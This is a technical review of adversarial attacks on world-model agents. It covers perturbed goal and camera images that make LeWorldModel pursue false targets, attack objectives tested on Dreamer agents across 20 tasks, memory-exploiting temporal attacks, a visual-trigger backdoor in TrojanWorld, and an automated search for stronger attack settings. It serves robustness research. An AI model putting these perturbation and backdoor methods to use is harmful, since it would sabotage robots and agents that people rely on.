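Narrowing the range of a variable usually weakens a correlation, so the higher correlations among close pairs are good evidence that latent distance follows physical state at short range. But with a correlation of 0.41, latent distance is still an imprecise guide.

Independent measurements support this account. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that LeWorldModel's planning cost rises with physical distance only over a short range in all four of its standard tasks. For one goal in the Two-Room navigation task, the rank correlation between cost and path length was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal but −0.17 over the whole arena. The paper's explanation is that the latent states lie near a curved surface, so the straight-line distance between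 two distant situations can be small.

They replaced the straight-line distance with the shortest path through a network of encoded training images. For Push-T goals 25 steps ahead, success hardly changed, going from 90.6% to 91.2%. For goals 50 steps ahead, it rose from 43.3% to 63.1%.

The planning results of Hu and colleagues fit the same pattern. Their method, SCALE, trains the encoder to make latent distances correlate with distances in physical state. It raised the Push-T correlation from 0.13 to 0.77, but success with the largest search budget rose only from 92.3% to 94.8%. A control encoder, trained only to make the state easy to read out, reached 94.5% with a correlation of 0.18. But in Two-Room, SCALE raised success from 87.8% to 99.7%, while the control reached 88.3%.

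The block's position therefore barely influences how LeWorldModel orders distant scenes, but the model is more sensitive when the block moves a few pixels. The attacks below depend mainly on this short-range sensitivity, because they move the block only slightly and use goals 25 steps ahead.

### Constructing the false scene

Bhosikar and colleagues use a targeted encoder attack to make the planner aim for the wrong block position. They obtain the target latent state by rendering the original scene again with the block moved or rotated and the disc and background unchanged. The attacker therefore needs both the encoder's weights and a way to produce an image of the false scene. Finding the perturbation takes about half a second per image on one graphics card.

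The attack minimises the distance to the target latent state, so a small distance would not prove that the encoded block had moved. Bhosikar and colleagues therefore trained a separate network, called a probe, on about 20,000 clean images to estimate the disc's position and the block's position and angle from a latent state. The attack never used the probe. On new clean images, the probe's median error was 1.2 pixels for the block's position, 1.3° for its angle and 2.3 pixels for the disc's position.

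An attack on the encoder counted as successful when the probe placed the object closer to its false position than to its true one. For rotations, the same rule applied to the angle. The last column gives the median drift in the probe's reading of the object that was not supposed to move.

| Change in the false scene | Success at 2/255 | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 | Drift of the other object |
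|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block moved 9 pixels | 64% | 95% | – | 3 pixels |
| Block moved 17 pixels | – | 73% | 98% | 6 pixels |
| Block moved 35 pixels | – | 24% | 90% | 12–16 pixels |
| Block rotated 45° | – | 81% | 95% | 7–9 pixels |
| Disc moved 9 pixels | 79% | 90% | – | under 1 pixel |

Larger displacements need a larger perturbation budget and are less selective. The 35-pixel attack also misplaces the disc by more than the task's error tolerance of about 8.8 pixels. Uniform noise of up to 8/255 met the success criterion in fewer than 1% of scenes. An untargeted attack at 1/255 corrupted the disc's position instead of moving only the block.

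### From an altered goal image to a failed episode

For the planning tests, Bhosikar and colleagues ran 300 Push-T episodes with clean images and repeated them under each attack, using the same random seeds for CEM. The agent succeeded in 87.0% of the clean episodes. Bhosikar and colleagues reproduced the 96% reported by Maes and colleagues on the original episodes, but other sets of episodes gave 85% to 87%. Comparing each attacked run with the clean run of the same episode keeps this variation out of the comparison between clean and attacked success rates.

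When the false goal was 17 pixels from the true one, altering only the goal image reduced success to 79.0% at 1/255, 62.0% at 2/255 and 32.3% at 4/255. The drop at 4/255 was 54.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7 to 60.7. The planner and dynamics model worked as usual, but the encoded goal had shifted in a direction that changed which rollouts had the lowest cost.

| Altered image | False scene | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 | Success with a clean picture of the false scene |
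|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Block moved 17 pixels | 32.3% | 21.3% | 18.3% |
| Goal | Block moved 35 pixels | 25.0% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Goal | Block rotated 45° | 32.0% | 25.3% | 28.0% |
| Camera | Block moved 17 pixels | 35.3% | 25.3% | 27.0% |

The last column shows a control in which the planner received an unperturbed image of the false scene. At 8/255, the altered images harmed performance about as much as this control did. Some control episodes still succeeded, perhaps because the planner missed the false target or pushed the block through the true target on the way to the false one.

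Two more controls rule out simpler explanations. Uniform noise of up to 8/255 left success at 87.7% when added to the goal image and 88.3% when added to the camera frames. Success was 85.3% with a fresh rendering of the true goal, so the rendering itself did little harm.

However, LeWorldModel does not tolerate every level of noise. *Flow-JEPA* (2026) shows individual Reacher and Push-T runs in which LeWorldModel completes the task with clean images but fails with noisy ones.

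At 4/255, the 35-pixel attack fooled the probe in only 24% of scenes, yet it reduced planning success to 25.0%, lower than the 17-pixel attack did. This is possible because the two measures have different thresholds. The attack fools the probe only if the encoded block moves more than half of the 35 pixels, while an error of about 9 pixels in the goal is enough to fail the task. An attacker who only wants the agent to fail therefore needs much less precision than one who wants the block in a particular place.

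In failed episodes, the block often moved towards the false goal. At 8/255, it ended nearer the false position than the true one in 65% of episodes for the 17-pixel target, 64% for the 35-pixel target and 47% for the rotation. At 1/255, the share for the 17-pixel target was 6%.

Ending nearer the false position is still a loose standard. The attack caused failure much more reliably than it produced the attacker's chosen outcome. In one set of 50 episodes attacked at 4/255, the number of successes fell from 47 to 15, so at least 32 episodes changed from success to failure. In 15 of those, the block stopped within the task's position tolerance of the false goal.

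### Altering the camera frames instead

In the camera attack, the goal image is correct, but the encoder places the block 17 pixels from its true position. The planner then searches for actions that would move the block to the goal from that wrong position. Success fell to 35.3% at 4/255, nearly the same as with an altered goal image.

Attacking the camera image requires a new perturbation each time the agent replans, while the goal image needs to be edited only once. The model's surprise score, which compares predicted latent states with encoded ones, also does not detect the goal attack, because the dynamics model never predicts the goal image.

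In Two-Room, the only other task on which Bhosikar and colleagues tested the camera attack, it was somewhat weaker than the goal-image attack. At 4/255, altering the camera image cut success from 86.0% to 46.4%, while altering the goal image cut it to 38.4%.

### The same attack on four tasks

Bhosikar and colleagues repeated the goal attack on LeWorldModel's other three standard tasks, with 250 episodes each. The false goal displaced the agent in Two-Room, the jointed arm in Reacher and the cube in Cube. Each task has its own weights, so the attacker computed perturbations separately for each encoder.

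| Task | Displacement in the false goal | Squared latent distance covered at 8/255 | Clean success | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 | Success with a clean picture of the false goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 17 pixels | 97% | 87.0% | 32.3% | 21.3% | 18.3% |
| Two-Room | 32 pixels | 86% | 86.0% | 38.4% | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Reacher | 0.4 radians (23°) | 82% | 61.2% | 29.6% | 26.0% | 17.6% |
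| Cube | 8 cm | 97% | 70.0% | 53.6% | 53.2% | 55.6% |

Noise of up to 8/255 changed the success rate by less than 1.5 percentage points in every task. The third column overstates how exact the attacks are because it uses squared distances. Reducing the squared distance by 97% still leaves 17% of the original distance, and reducing it by 82% leaves 42%.

In Two-Room, the attack at 8/255 lowered success by 8 points more than a clean picture of the false goal did, so success with that picture isn't a lower limit. A latent state that matches neither the true scene nor the false one may be worse for the planner than one that matches either, although the difference is modest over 250 episodes.

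Reacher's clean success rate here, 61.2%, is unusually low. Using the same published weights and the original procedure, You and colleagues measured 82.7%. The cause of the gap is unclear. The attack still had a large effect in the paired runs, but the size of the drop might differ with a stronger clean agent.

The Cube task shows that fooling the encoder is not enough to make an agent fail. In 73.2% of its episodes, the cube started within 4 cm of the goal, compared with under 9% in the other tasks. In the remaining 67 episodes, the planner succeeded only 38.8% of the time without an attack, so there were few successes to prevent. The attack reduced that rate to 28.4%, but the confidence interval for the change includes zero, ranging from a 25.4-point loss to a 4.5-point gain.

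On Cube, the attack mostly reduced success in episodes that began with the cube near its goal. The success rate in these episodes fell from 81.4% to 62.3%, a loss of 35 successes, compared with a loss of 7 in episodes where the cube had to move. A false goal can apparently make the arm disturb a cube that it should have left alone.

The exact share of easy episodes is uncertain, since the 38% that You and colleagues give is for the original sampling procedure. They exclude easy episodes from their main tests. Repeating the attack on a large set of episodes chosen the same way would measure Cube's vulnerability better.

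### Why the false scene has to look like the training images

An attack experiment can go wrong if the target image differs from the training images in some irrelevant way. Bhosikar and colleagues ran into this problem on Reacher, where their renderer drew the chequered floor slightly out of line with the floor in the training data. For the same arm pose, this misalignment moved the latent state by 223 squared units, more than the 193 produced by moving the arm 0.4 radians. In the other three tasks, re-rendering a scene moved the latent state by at most 0.34.

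The misaligned floor could make an attack appear to succeed. Replacing the goal image with a new rendering of the same goal reduced the success rate from 56.0% to 27.3%, although the arm had not moved and the image contained no perturbation. Anyone using such renderings as false goals would have wrongly attributed most of that drop to the arm's false position.

The same fault could also make the attack look less effective than it was. When both the original and the false image came from the faulty renderer, the attack covered only 60% of the squared latent distance at 8/255, compared with 82% for real training frames. The final Reacher tests therefore used false goals taken from another frame of the same recorded episode, with the arm in a different pose.

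A separate probe confirmed that the attack on these real frames changed the encoded arm pose. At 8/255, the pose decoded by the probe was 20.1° from the true pose, far outside the 2.9° tolerance, but also 11.9° from the attacker's target. It came within 4.9° of the target only at 16/255. Much of Reacher's failure at the lower budget may therefore come from an encoded arm pose that matches neither the true pose nor the attacker's target.

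Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found a similar problem without any attack. Singh tested reproductions of LeWorldModel in a simplified Two-Room display with the same layout but a different border and a slightly different door. Once encoded, its images lay 61.03 units from the nearest training image, while training images typically lay 2.43 units from their nearest neighbours. The agents did worse than random actions. Changing only the renderer reproduced this failure, so it can't be used to judge the planner.

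A position probe did not reveal the fault because Singh had tested the probe only on real frames. Singh now measures the latent distance between test and training images before every planning run. This check takes little effort and would also catch a bad target image in an attack study.

### How far the results extend

All four agents share LeWorldModel's design and ran in simulation. The attacker had full access to the encoder and altered digital images directly. DINO-WM's pretrained encoder could respond differently to these attacks. No one has reported whether SCALE's changed geometry makes the encoder easier or harder to attack.

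The path-based cost of You and colleagues improves planning towards distant goals, but it would probably not stop this attack. It links the encoded goal to the nearest encoded training images. If an altered goal image has almost the same latent state as a real scene with the block elsewhere, the nearest training images will also show the block in the wrong place.

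## How agents with recurrent memory carry an attack forward

LeWorldModel encodes the current image each time it plans, so it starts largely afresh. But a Dreamer agent's memory can carry the effect of an altered frame forward after the images are clean again. Wrong actions caused by the attack also have lasting effects, because they leave the robot or the objects around it in a different place. Experiments show that attacks on Dreamer agents can do lasting harm, but not yet how much of that harm comes from the memory.

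### One altered frame, step by step

Suppose a Dreamer agent is balancing a pole on a cart, and an attacker alters a single frame at time $t$. Primes mark the quantities that the attack changes.

1. Before the frame arrives, the agent has already computed the memory $h_t$ from earlier states and actions. The altered frame can't change $h_t$ or the prior that the network forecasts from it.
2. The encoder combines $h_t$ with the altered frame and produces a wrong posterior, $z'_t$.
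3. The policy receives $h_t$ and $z'_t$ and returns a wrong action, $a'_t$.
4. The cart moves under that action, so the next real scene differs from the one a clean frame would have led to.
5. The memory update includes the wrong state: $h'_{t+1} = f(h_t, z'_t, a'_t)$.
6. The network forecasts the next prior from $h'_{t+1}$, so this forecast is off before the next image arrives.

The action in step 5 is a poor choice, but the agent did take it, so the only false information in the update is $z'_t$.

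If the next frame is clean, the encoder can correct anything that a single image shows, such as the pole's angle. The agent's estimate of speed is harder to correct because it also depends on earlier frames. If the altered frame made an upright pole look tilted to the right and the clean one shows it upright, the agent may infer from its memory that the pole is swinging to the left. It would then act against a swing that isn't happening, and the error might take several clean frames to disappear.

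For small perturbations, Zhang and colleagues write the combined effect of all altered frames on the current action as a sum. In the notation used here, it is

$$\Delta a_t \approx \sum_{k \le t} J_\pi \,(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{k+1})\, B_k\, J_E(o_k)\, \delta_k$$

The factors apply from right to left. $J_E$ converts the pixel change in frame $k$ into a change in the encoder's output, and $B_k$ converts that into a change in the agent's state (its memory and posterior). Each $A$ carries the state change forward one step, including any correction from the new image. $J_\pi$ converts the remaining state change into a change in the action.

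The values below illustrate how quickly an error can fade when $A$ is a single number and every altered frame pushes the state by 1 in the same direction. They are not measurements.

| Error in the agent's state | A = 0.5 | A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One altered frame, after four clean ones | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Every frame altered, highest level | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Every second frame altered, highest level | 1.3 | 5.3 |
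| Every fourth frame altered, highest level | 1.1 | 2.9 |

The formula leaves out step 4. It treats the later images as fixed, although the agent's wrong actions change what the camera sees, so it covers only the errors that pass through the memory.

### Five attack objectives on 20 tasks

ARB4WM, which Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, compares attacks on different parts of this process. They trained four Dreamer-type agents with the same training budget and model size, then attacked them on ten robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld and ten DMC tasks. The attacker had full access to the weights and altered images only during evaluation. Each result is an average over 20 runs.

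The attacker maximises one of five quantities:

| Attack | Quantity to maximise | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Policy divergence | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{clean}} \parallel \pi_{\text{adv}})$ | Change the distribution of actions |
| Policy entropy | $\mathcal{H}(\pi_{\text{adv}})$ | Make the choice of action more random |
| Value suppression | $-V(z'_t, h'_t)$ | Lower the predicted future reward |
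| Latent drift | $\lVert z'_t - z_t \rVert^2 + \lVert h'_t - h_t \rVert^2$ | Move the latent state and memory away from their clean values |
| Prior–posterior mismatch | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z_t) \parallel p(z_t))$ | Make the encoded state disagree with the forecast |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here $\pi$ is the policy's distribution over actions, $q$ the posterior and $p$ the prior.

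The memory term in latent drift has less influence than it appears to have in the formula. In the Dreamer update described above, $h_t$ is computed before the current frame arrives, so changing that frame cannot change $h_t$. The attack can affect the memory only by altering $z'_t$, and its objective doesn't include the error's effect on the next memory update.

To summarise performance over several perturbation budgets, the benchmark uses the normalised area under the curve (nAUC). With $R(\epsilon_k)$ for the score at budget $\epsilon_k$, it is

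$$\text{nAUC} = \frac{1}{C\,(\epsilon_K - \epsilon_0)} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{R(\epsilon_k) + R(\epsilon_{k+1})}{2}\,(\epsilon_{k+1} - \epsilon_k)$$

The constant $C$ is 1,000 for DMC returns and 1 for MetaWorld success rates. Suppose an agent's return is 900 without an attack and 600, 300 and 100 at budgets of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. The area under the return curve is 56, and dividing it by 1,000 × 0.12 gives an nAUC of 0.467. A higher nAUC means a more robust agent, but an agent that declines steadily can have the same nAUC as one that collapses only at the largest budget.

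Zhang and colleagues call the measure clean-normalised, but $C$ is the same for every agent. An agent with a clean return of 859 therefore can't be expected to score much above 0.859, even if attacks don't reduce its return.

### How the four agents compare

All four agents process images the same way at run time, but they differ in the training signal that shapes their latent states. Dreamer learns to reconstruct the image, while R2-Dreamer is penalized for storing the same information in several coordinates. Dreamer-InfoNCE learns to match each latent state to its own image among many others, and Dreamer-Pro groups similar images around learned prototypes.

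| Agent | DMC clean return | DMC nAUC, random noise | DMC nAUC, mismatch attack | MetaWorld clean success | MetaWorld nAUC, random noise | MetaWorld nAUC, mismatch attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 943 | 0.804 | 0.402 | 100% | 0.916 | 0.548 |
| R2-Dreamer | 929 | 0.819 | 0.421 | 98% | 0.873 | 0.651 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 903 | 0.763 | 0.382 | 100% | 0.930 | 0.656 |
| Dreamer-Pro | 859 | 0.597 | 0.301 | 97% | 0.626 | 0.389 |

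R2-Dreamer has the highest overall average on both benchmarks, 0.612 on MetaWorld and 0.452 on DMC, and Dreamer-Pro has the lowest. These averages cover five calculated attacks and random noise. Without the random noise, R2-Dreamer's averages are 0.560 on MetaWorld and 0.379 on DMC.

Dreamer-Pro ranks low partly because it is sensitive to degraded images in general. Random noise alone lowers its MetaWorld score to 0.626. On DMC, the mismatch attack leaves every agent with 50% to 51% of its score under random noise, so by this measure Dreamer-Pro is no more vulnerable to the calculated pattern than the others. On MetaWorld, the agents still differ, with R2-Dreamer keeping 75% of its random-noise score and Dreamer 60%.

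Zhang and colleagues suggest that R2-Dreamer's penalty stops one fragile image feature from disturbing many latent coordinates at once. For Dreamer-Pro, they suggest that a small change near the boundary between two prototypes can have a large effect. Both explanations are plausible but untested. The second would have to work through training, because the agents use the same calculations at run time and differ only in how they were trained. Crossing a prototype boundary can't directly change an action, but training with such boundaries may have made the encoder more sensitive.

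### Why moving the latent state far is not the most harmful attack

The ARB4WM abstract states that attacks on predicted value, latent representations and latent dynamics can be as damaging as direct attacks on the policy. The detailed results show clearer differences between these attacks. For each of the 80 combinations of agent and task, Zhang and colleagues identified the objective with the lowest nAUC. The table gives the number of combinations in which each objective had the lowest nAUC, and the average scores of two agents.

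| Attack | Strongest in (of 80) | R2-Dreamer, MetaWorld | R2-Dreamer, DMC | Dreamer-InfoNCE, MetaWorld | Dreamer-InfoNCE, DMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value suppression | 32 | 0.497 | 0.350 | 0.427 | 0.313 |
| Policy entropy | 28 | 0.468 | 0.381 | 0.436 | 0.304 |
| Policy divergence | 12 | 0.587 | 0.351 | 0.519 | 0.319 |
| Latent drift | 4 | 0.597 | 0.391 | 0.571 | 0.354 |
| Prior–posterior mismatch | 4 | 0.651 | 0.421 | 0.656 | 0.382 |
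| Random noise | – | 0.873 | 0.819 | 0.930 | 0.763 |

The counts exaggerate the differences, because an attack that narrowly comes second in every task scores zero. Measured from the random-noise score, latent drift did about 90% as much damage as the strongest attack for the same agent on DMC, and about 70% as much on MetaWorld. It came fairly close to policy divergence on both benchmarks, which partly supports the abstract's claim. An evaluator who tested only latent drift would find a serious weakness but usually underestimate it, especially on robot-arm tasks.

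The latent drift objective increases with distance in any direction, and the mismatch objective increases with any disagreement with the forecast. Both can increase through changes unrelated to what the agent needs for the task.

Even a direct attack on the policy can aim at the wrong thing. For a single action with a bell-shaped distribution, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the policy divergence is

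$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu')^2}{2\sigma'^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Moving the mean by one standard deviation gives a divergence of 0.5. Halving the standard deviation without moving the mean gives 0.81, although the agent would take the same average action, only more consistently. The optimiser can therefore reach a high divergence without making the agent's behaviour much worse.

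Policy divergence and latent drift may also have been weaker because the ARB4WM procedure starts at the unaltered image, where both have a zero gradient, as does the untargeted encoder attack. The attacks still worked, so something evidently supplied a direction, perhaps the random sampling of $z_t$ or differences left by earlier altered frames. But a first step based on sampling noise is a poor one, and the single-step attacks, which make up half of each average, take only that step. This can't explain why the mismatch attack was weak, because its gradient is not generally zero at an unaltered image.

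In a smaller test of which parts of an image influence the policy, Zhang and colleagues covered small areas of one Reacher frame and measured how much the average action changed. Averaged over the four agents, the target area's share of this influence fell from about 3.4% to 2.3% under attack. The mismatch attack moved the centre of influence furthest from the target, although it rarely harmed performance the most. The test used only one frame, so it illustrates the difference between internal disturbance and lost reward but doesn't establish a pattern.

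### How an attack on predicted value changes actions

It isn't obvious why value suppression works, because a trained Dreamer agent doesn't use its value predictor to choose actions. Zhang and colleagues point out that predicted values help train the policy and score imagined rollouts. But their attacks happen after training, with all weights fixed, so a falsely low value can't change the policy.

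The attack has to work through the features that the value predictor and the policy share. The attacker changes pixels to shift the posterior in a direction that lowers the predicted value. The policy receives the same shifted posterior, and its action changes if it also responds to that direction. Deleting the value predictor from the running agent would not protect the agent, because the attacker can compute the perturbation with a separate copy of the predictor.

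Lowering the predicted value probably works well because it changes the latent state in ways that matter for the task. The value predictor has learned to give low scores to situations such as a falling pole or an arm far from its target. If the attack moves the latent state of a balanced pole towards that of a falling one, the policy may correct for a fall and knock the real pole over. A shift of the same length in an arbitrary direction may not resemble any situation that calls for a different action.

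The entropy attack may work in a similar way. The entropy of a bell-shaped distribution depends only on its spread, so the objective does not directly reward moving the average action in a wrong direction. If the agent samples its actions, a wider spread makes its movements less precise. The attack may also push the latent state towards situations in which the policy never learned a clear response, which would change the average action too. Value and entropy attacks transferred best between agents, which fits the idea that they use features that several agents share.

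One could test these explanations by comparing attacks that shift $z_t$ by the same distance. If value suppression still changed the action more and reduced reward more, the direction of its shift would be the cause. ARB4WM fixes the pixel budget instead, so its attacks may also differ in how far they move the latent state.

### Early, late and occasional attacks

Zhang and colleagues studied timing by attacking different sets of frames on four DMC tasks, with budgets up to 0.12. The table gives the score under random noise and the average score over the five calculated attacks.

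| Frames altered | R2-Dreamer, noise | R2-Dreamer, attacks | Dreamer-InfoNCE, noise | Dreamer-InfoNCE, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.912 | 0.515 | 0.872 | 0.440 |
| First half of the episode | 0.935 | 0.712 | 0.903 | 0.637 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.936 | 0.782 | 0.926 | 0.765 |
| Every second frame | 0.922 | 0.740 | 0.913 | 0.694 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.954 | 0.934 | 0.953 | 0.900 |
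| Every sixth frame | 0.962 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.928 |

Early attacks did more harm than late ones, although both altered half of the frames. Dreamer and Dreamer-Pro also scored lower under early mismatch attacks (0.748 and 0.703) than under late ones (0.802 and 0.783). Altering every second frame did less harm than early attacks but more than late ones. When every fourth frame was altered, most attacks did little more harm than noise, but value suppression still lowered R2-Dreamer's score to 0.890, compared with 0.954 for noise.

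The agents recovered a good deal once an early attack stopped. Stopping the attack halfway through the episode, instead of continuing it, raised both agents' average scores by 0.197. The first half is the same in both conditions, so the agents must have gained this reward after the attack stopped. A DMC return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so the second half can contribute at most 0.5 to the score.

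Separate returns for the two halves would show how fully R2-Dreamer recovered after an early attack stopped. If it earned equal rewards in both halves under a continuous attack, each half contributed about 0.26. It would then have earned about 0.45 in the second half after an early attack, close to the 0.47 expected with noise. But if a continuous attack does more damage as it goes on, the first half contributed more than 0.26 and the recovery was less complete.

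### Damaged memory or a bad physical position

Zhang and colleagues take the greater harm from early attacks as a sign that errors persist in the recurrent memory, though they also mention that the agent's trajectory has not yet settled. A simpler explanation is that the early mistakes leave the agent in a bad position. A walking figure that has fallen over has to get up before it can earn much reward again, even if its memory is accurate or it has no memory at all.

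Early attacks also have more time to reduce rewards, since they do so while they run and possibly afterwards, whereas a late attack can do so only in the second half of the episode. Any lasting effect, physical or internal, would therefore make early attacks look more harmful.

The results for individual objectives don't favour the memory explanation. If stored errors caused most of the difference, the gap between early and late harm should be largest for attacks on the latent state. For R2-Dreamer, the gap was 0.056 under latent drift, 0.057 under policy divergence and 0.113 under policy entropy. For Dreamer-InfoNCE, it was 0.126 under both latent drift and policy divergence, and 0.182 under policy entropy. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because none of the five objectives is designed to cause lasting changes and every wrong posterior enters the memory.

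The results of attacking alternating frames are also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues conclude from them that the memory doesn't fully recover during a single clean frame. But an agent that recovered immediately would still take a wrong action on half of its steps, and that alone could greatly reduce its reward.

In the simple model with a single number $A$, altering every fourth frame instead of every second halves the average error, whatever the value of $A$. The measured loss relative to noise fell much further, from 0.182 to 0.020 for R2-Dreamer and from 0.219 to 0.053 for Dreamer-InfoNCE. Brief errors therefore seem to do almost no harm until they come often enough. The memory may return to an accurate state between attacks, but ordinary feedback control could have the same effect, since three good actions can undo one bad one.

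*Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) raises a related objection to half-sequence tests of world-model agents. Without comparable non-adversarial disturbances, these tests can't show whether poor recovery comes from the calculated pattern or from the length of the disturbance. The paper's own experiments use robot policies that take images and written instructions. Their controls include covering part of the image and matching the size of the action errors and how long they keep the same direction. ARB4WM's random noise is a weaker control because it causes far less harm while it is present. Even so, all four agents scored slightly lower with early noise than with late noise, which suggests that part of the timing effect doesn't depend on adversarial patterns.

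Disturbing the memory directly is another way to isolate its role. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) does this by adding random noise to the recurrent state of trained game-playing and maze-solving policies at one time step, leaving the images and the environment's rules unchanged. In two games, *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, the recurrent state could take a long time to approach a stable pattern again. Memory can therefore prolong a disturbance that didn't come from an image, though the environment may have contributed to the delay, because the changed memory can alter later actions and the scenes that follow. These policies also differ from Dreamer, and random noise in the memory may not resemble the error that an altered image produces.

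A cleaner test for Dreamer would repeat the episode in the simulator. When the attack stops, the experimenter could recompute the agent's memory from unaltered images of the same trajectory and the actions the agent actually took. The body and objects would stay where the attack left them, but the memory would contain no false images. Comparing this agent with one that keeps its attacked memory would measure how much of the later drop in performance comes from memory.

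### Attacks designed to outlast the altered frames

In *Adversarial Attacks Against World Models*, a second June 2026 paper from the ARB4WM group, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) deliberately try to exploit the agent's memory. They describe two attacks in addition to the usual ones, which require full access to the agent. They test the original car-racing architecture of Ha and Schmidhuber and an early Dreamer agent, on fewer tasks than ARB4WM.

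The Latent Space Attack targets only the perception module, which turns images into latent states. The attacker therefore doesn't need the weights of the memory or the policy, which process the resulting error like any other input. This is the same basic approach as the encoder attacks on LeWorldModel, applied to agents with memory.

The Temporal Enhancement Attack adds a loss that spans several frames, so that a change to one frame also affects future decisions. A general objective of this kind is

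$$\max_{\lVert \delta_t \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L_t + \lambda L_{t+1} + \lambda^2 L_{t+2} + \dots + \lambda^K L_{t+K}$$

Here $L_{t+k}$ measures the harm $k$ steps later, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to later harm. With $\lambda = 0$, the objective counts only harm at the current frame, as the five ARB4WM objectives do. The gradients of the later terms pass through the memory updates, so they favour errors that the memory preserves over larger errors that the next clean frame would correct. The attacker must also estimate future images or latent states, and could use the agent's own world model to do so.

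Backdoor experiments suggest that an attack's effect doesn't automatically persist after its trigger disappears. In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) altered the weights of world models so that a magenta sphere in the scene made the agent perform a chosen action. The sphere appeared halfway through the episode and stayed visible for about 16% of it. In one version, they trained the model to produce the action only while the sphere was visible, and in another they trained it to continue for some steps afterwards.

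On a DMC task in which a DreamerV3 agent spins an object with a finger, both versions of the attack controlled the agent almost perfectly while the sphere was visible. The average distance between the agent's action and the one the attacker chose was 0.018 without the extra training and 0.017 with it. After the sphere disappeared, the distance rose to 0.799 without the extra training, close to the 0.927 of an unmodified agent, but was only 0.008 with it. Return fell by 21% without the extra training and by 50% with it. Without that training, the visual trigger thus lost most of its control over the action when it left the scene, even though it had been entering the agent's memory for many steps.

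The table compares agents with and without recurrent memory by their average distance from the chosen action on two DMC tasks, with the extra training included.

| Agent | Recurrent memory | Unmodified agent, after the sphere disappears | Backdoored agent, sphere visible | Backdoored agent, after the sphere disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 0.961 | 0.030 | 0.138 |
| R2-Dreamer | Yes | 0.945 | 0.026 | 0.033 |
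| TD-MPC2 | No | 0.880 | 0.217 | 0.866 |

Once the sphere was gone, the backdoor had almost no influence on TD-MPC2's actions but still largely controlled the two agents with memory. A bad physical position alone doesn't easily explain the difference, because TD-MPC2 also had to continue from wherever the chosen actions had left it. However, the comparison is imperfect because Huang and colleagues trained the effect to persist for eight steps in the recurrent agents but only two in TD-MPC2, and the backdoor already had less control over TD-MPC2 while the sphere was visible.

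## What an attacker needs: model access, transfer and search

Almost all the attacks described so far used the weights of the agent under attack. An outsider may have much less access. Their options depend on which parts of the agent they can download, imitate or query, and on whether they can tamper with the weights before the user installs them.

| What the attacker has | What it makes possible | Main difficulty |
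|---|---|---|
| All the weights | Perturbations aimed at the actions, the predicted values or the ranking of rollouts | Developers may keep parts of the agent private |
| The encoder's weights only | Moving the latent state or the encoded goal, away from its true value or towards a chosen one | No way to check how the planner will respond |
| A similar model | Reusing a perturbation computed on the substitute | It may have no effect on the target |
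| Queries only | Searching for a perturbation by trial and error | Each image may take many queries |
| Control of the released weights | Hiding a response to a chosen visual trigger | The user has to adopt the poisoned model |

The LeWorldModel experiments show that an attacker may need only the encoder, but Bhosikar and colleagues also had the simulator, which supplied their pictures of the false scenes. An attacker without the simulator would have to estimate the positions of the objects from camera images and build such a picture. Bhosikar and colleagues expect this to be feasible because a small network can read the positions from clean latent states, but they did not try it.

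### Searching for the strongest attack

Even an attacker with all the weights has to choose a method, a perturbation budget and a number of steps. Poor choices make an agent look more robust than it is. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, May 2026) treats this choice as a search problem. Testing a setting means running whole episodes, so the search can try only a few settings. WMAttack starts from settings that worked on tasks where the agent's latent states and actions followed similar patterns. A small language model then proposes new settings based on the results. WMAttack runs short trials first, then tests the most promising settings on more episodes.

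The study measures harm by the normalised drop in return:

$$D = \frac{J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{adv}}}{|J_{\text{clean}}| + 1}$$

Here $J_{\text{clean}}$ and $J_{\text{adv}}$ are the average returns without and with the attack. A drop of 0 means the attack did no harm, and a drop near 1 means the agent lost almost all of a positive return. The drop exceeds 1 when the attacked return is clearly negative. In Pong, for example, a fall from 20 to −20 gives 40/21, or about 1.9.

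| Agent | Tasks | Drop with random settings | Drop with WMAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 26 Atari games | 0.446 | 1.034 |
| DreamerV3 | 20 DMC tasks | 0.352 | 0.682 |
| DreamerV2 | 10 Atari games | – | 0.539 |
| DreamerV2 | 10 DMC tasks | – | 0.397 |
| IRIS, a transformer-based agent | 10 Atari games | – | 0.550 |
| TD-MPC2 | 10 DMC tasks | – | 0.621 |

Private Eye, with a drop of 7.146, inflates the Atari average. Without it, the average drop is 0.79 for WMAttack and 0.41 for random settings. The median drops over all 26 games are 0.81 and 0.31, so the gap does not depend on this outlier.

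On two DMC tasks, an evaluator who tried only random settings would have called both agents robust. The drop with those settings was 0.049 on a ball-catching task and 0.064 on the harder version of Reacher. WMAttack found settings that raised the drops to 0.865 and 0.860.

The choice of attack method matters as much as its settings. On a task where a four-legged figure has to run, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size did no harm (a drop of −0.022), while an attack designed for world models caused a drop of 0.925 on the same agent. The most effective methods also differed between the two benchmarks, so a single standard attack would have missed serious weaknesses in either one.

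A drop of zero doesn't prove robustness. In Freeway and the pendulum task, the chosen attacks changed about half of the agent's actions, but no attack reduced the return, most likely because the agent scored nothing even without an attack. Changing many actions also doesn't necessarily do much harm. On the easier Reacher task, the attack changed 94% of the actions, but the drop was only 0.139.

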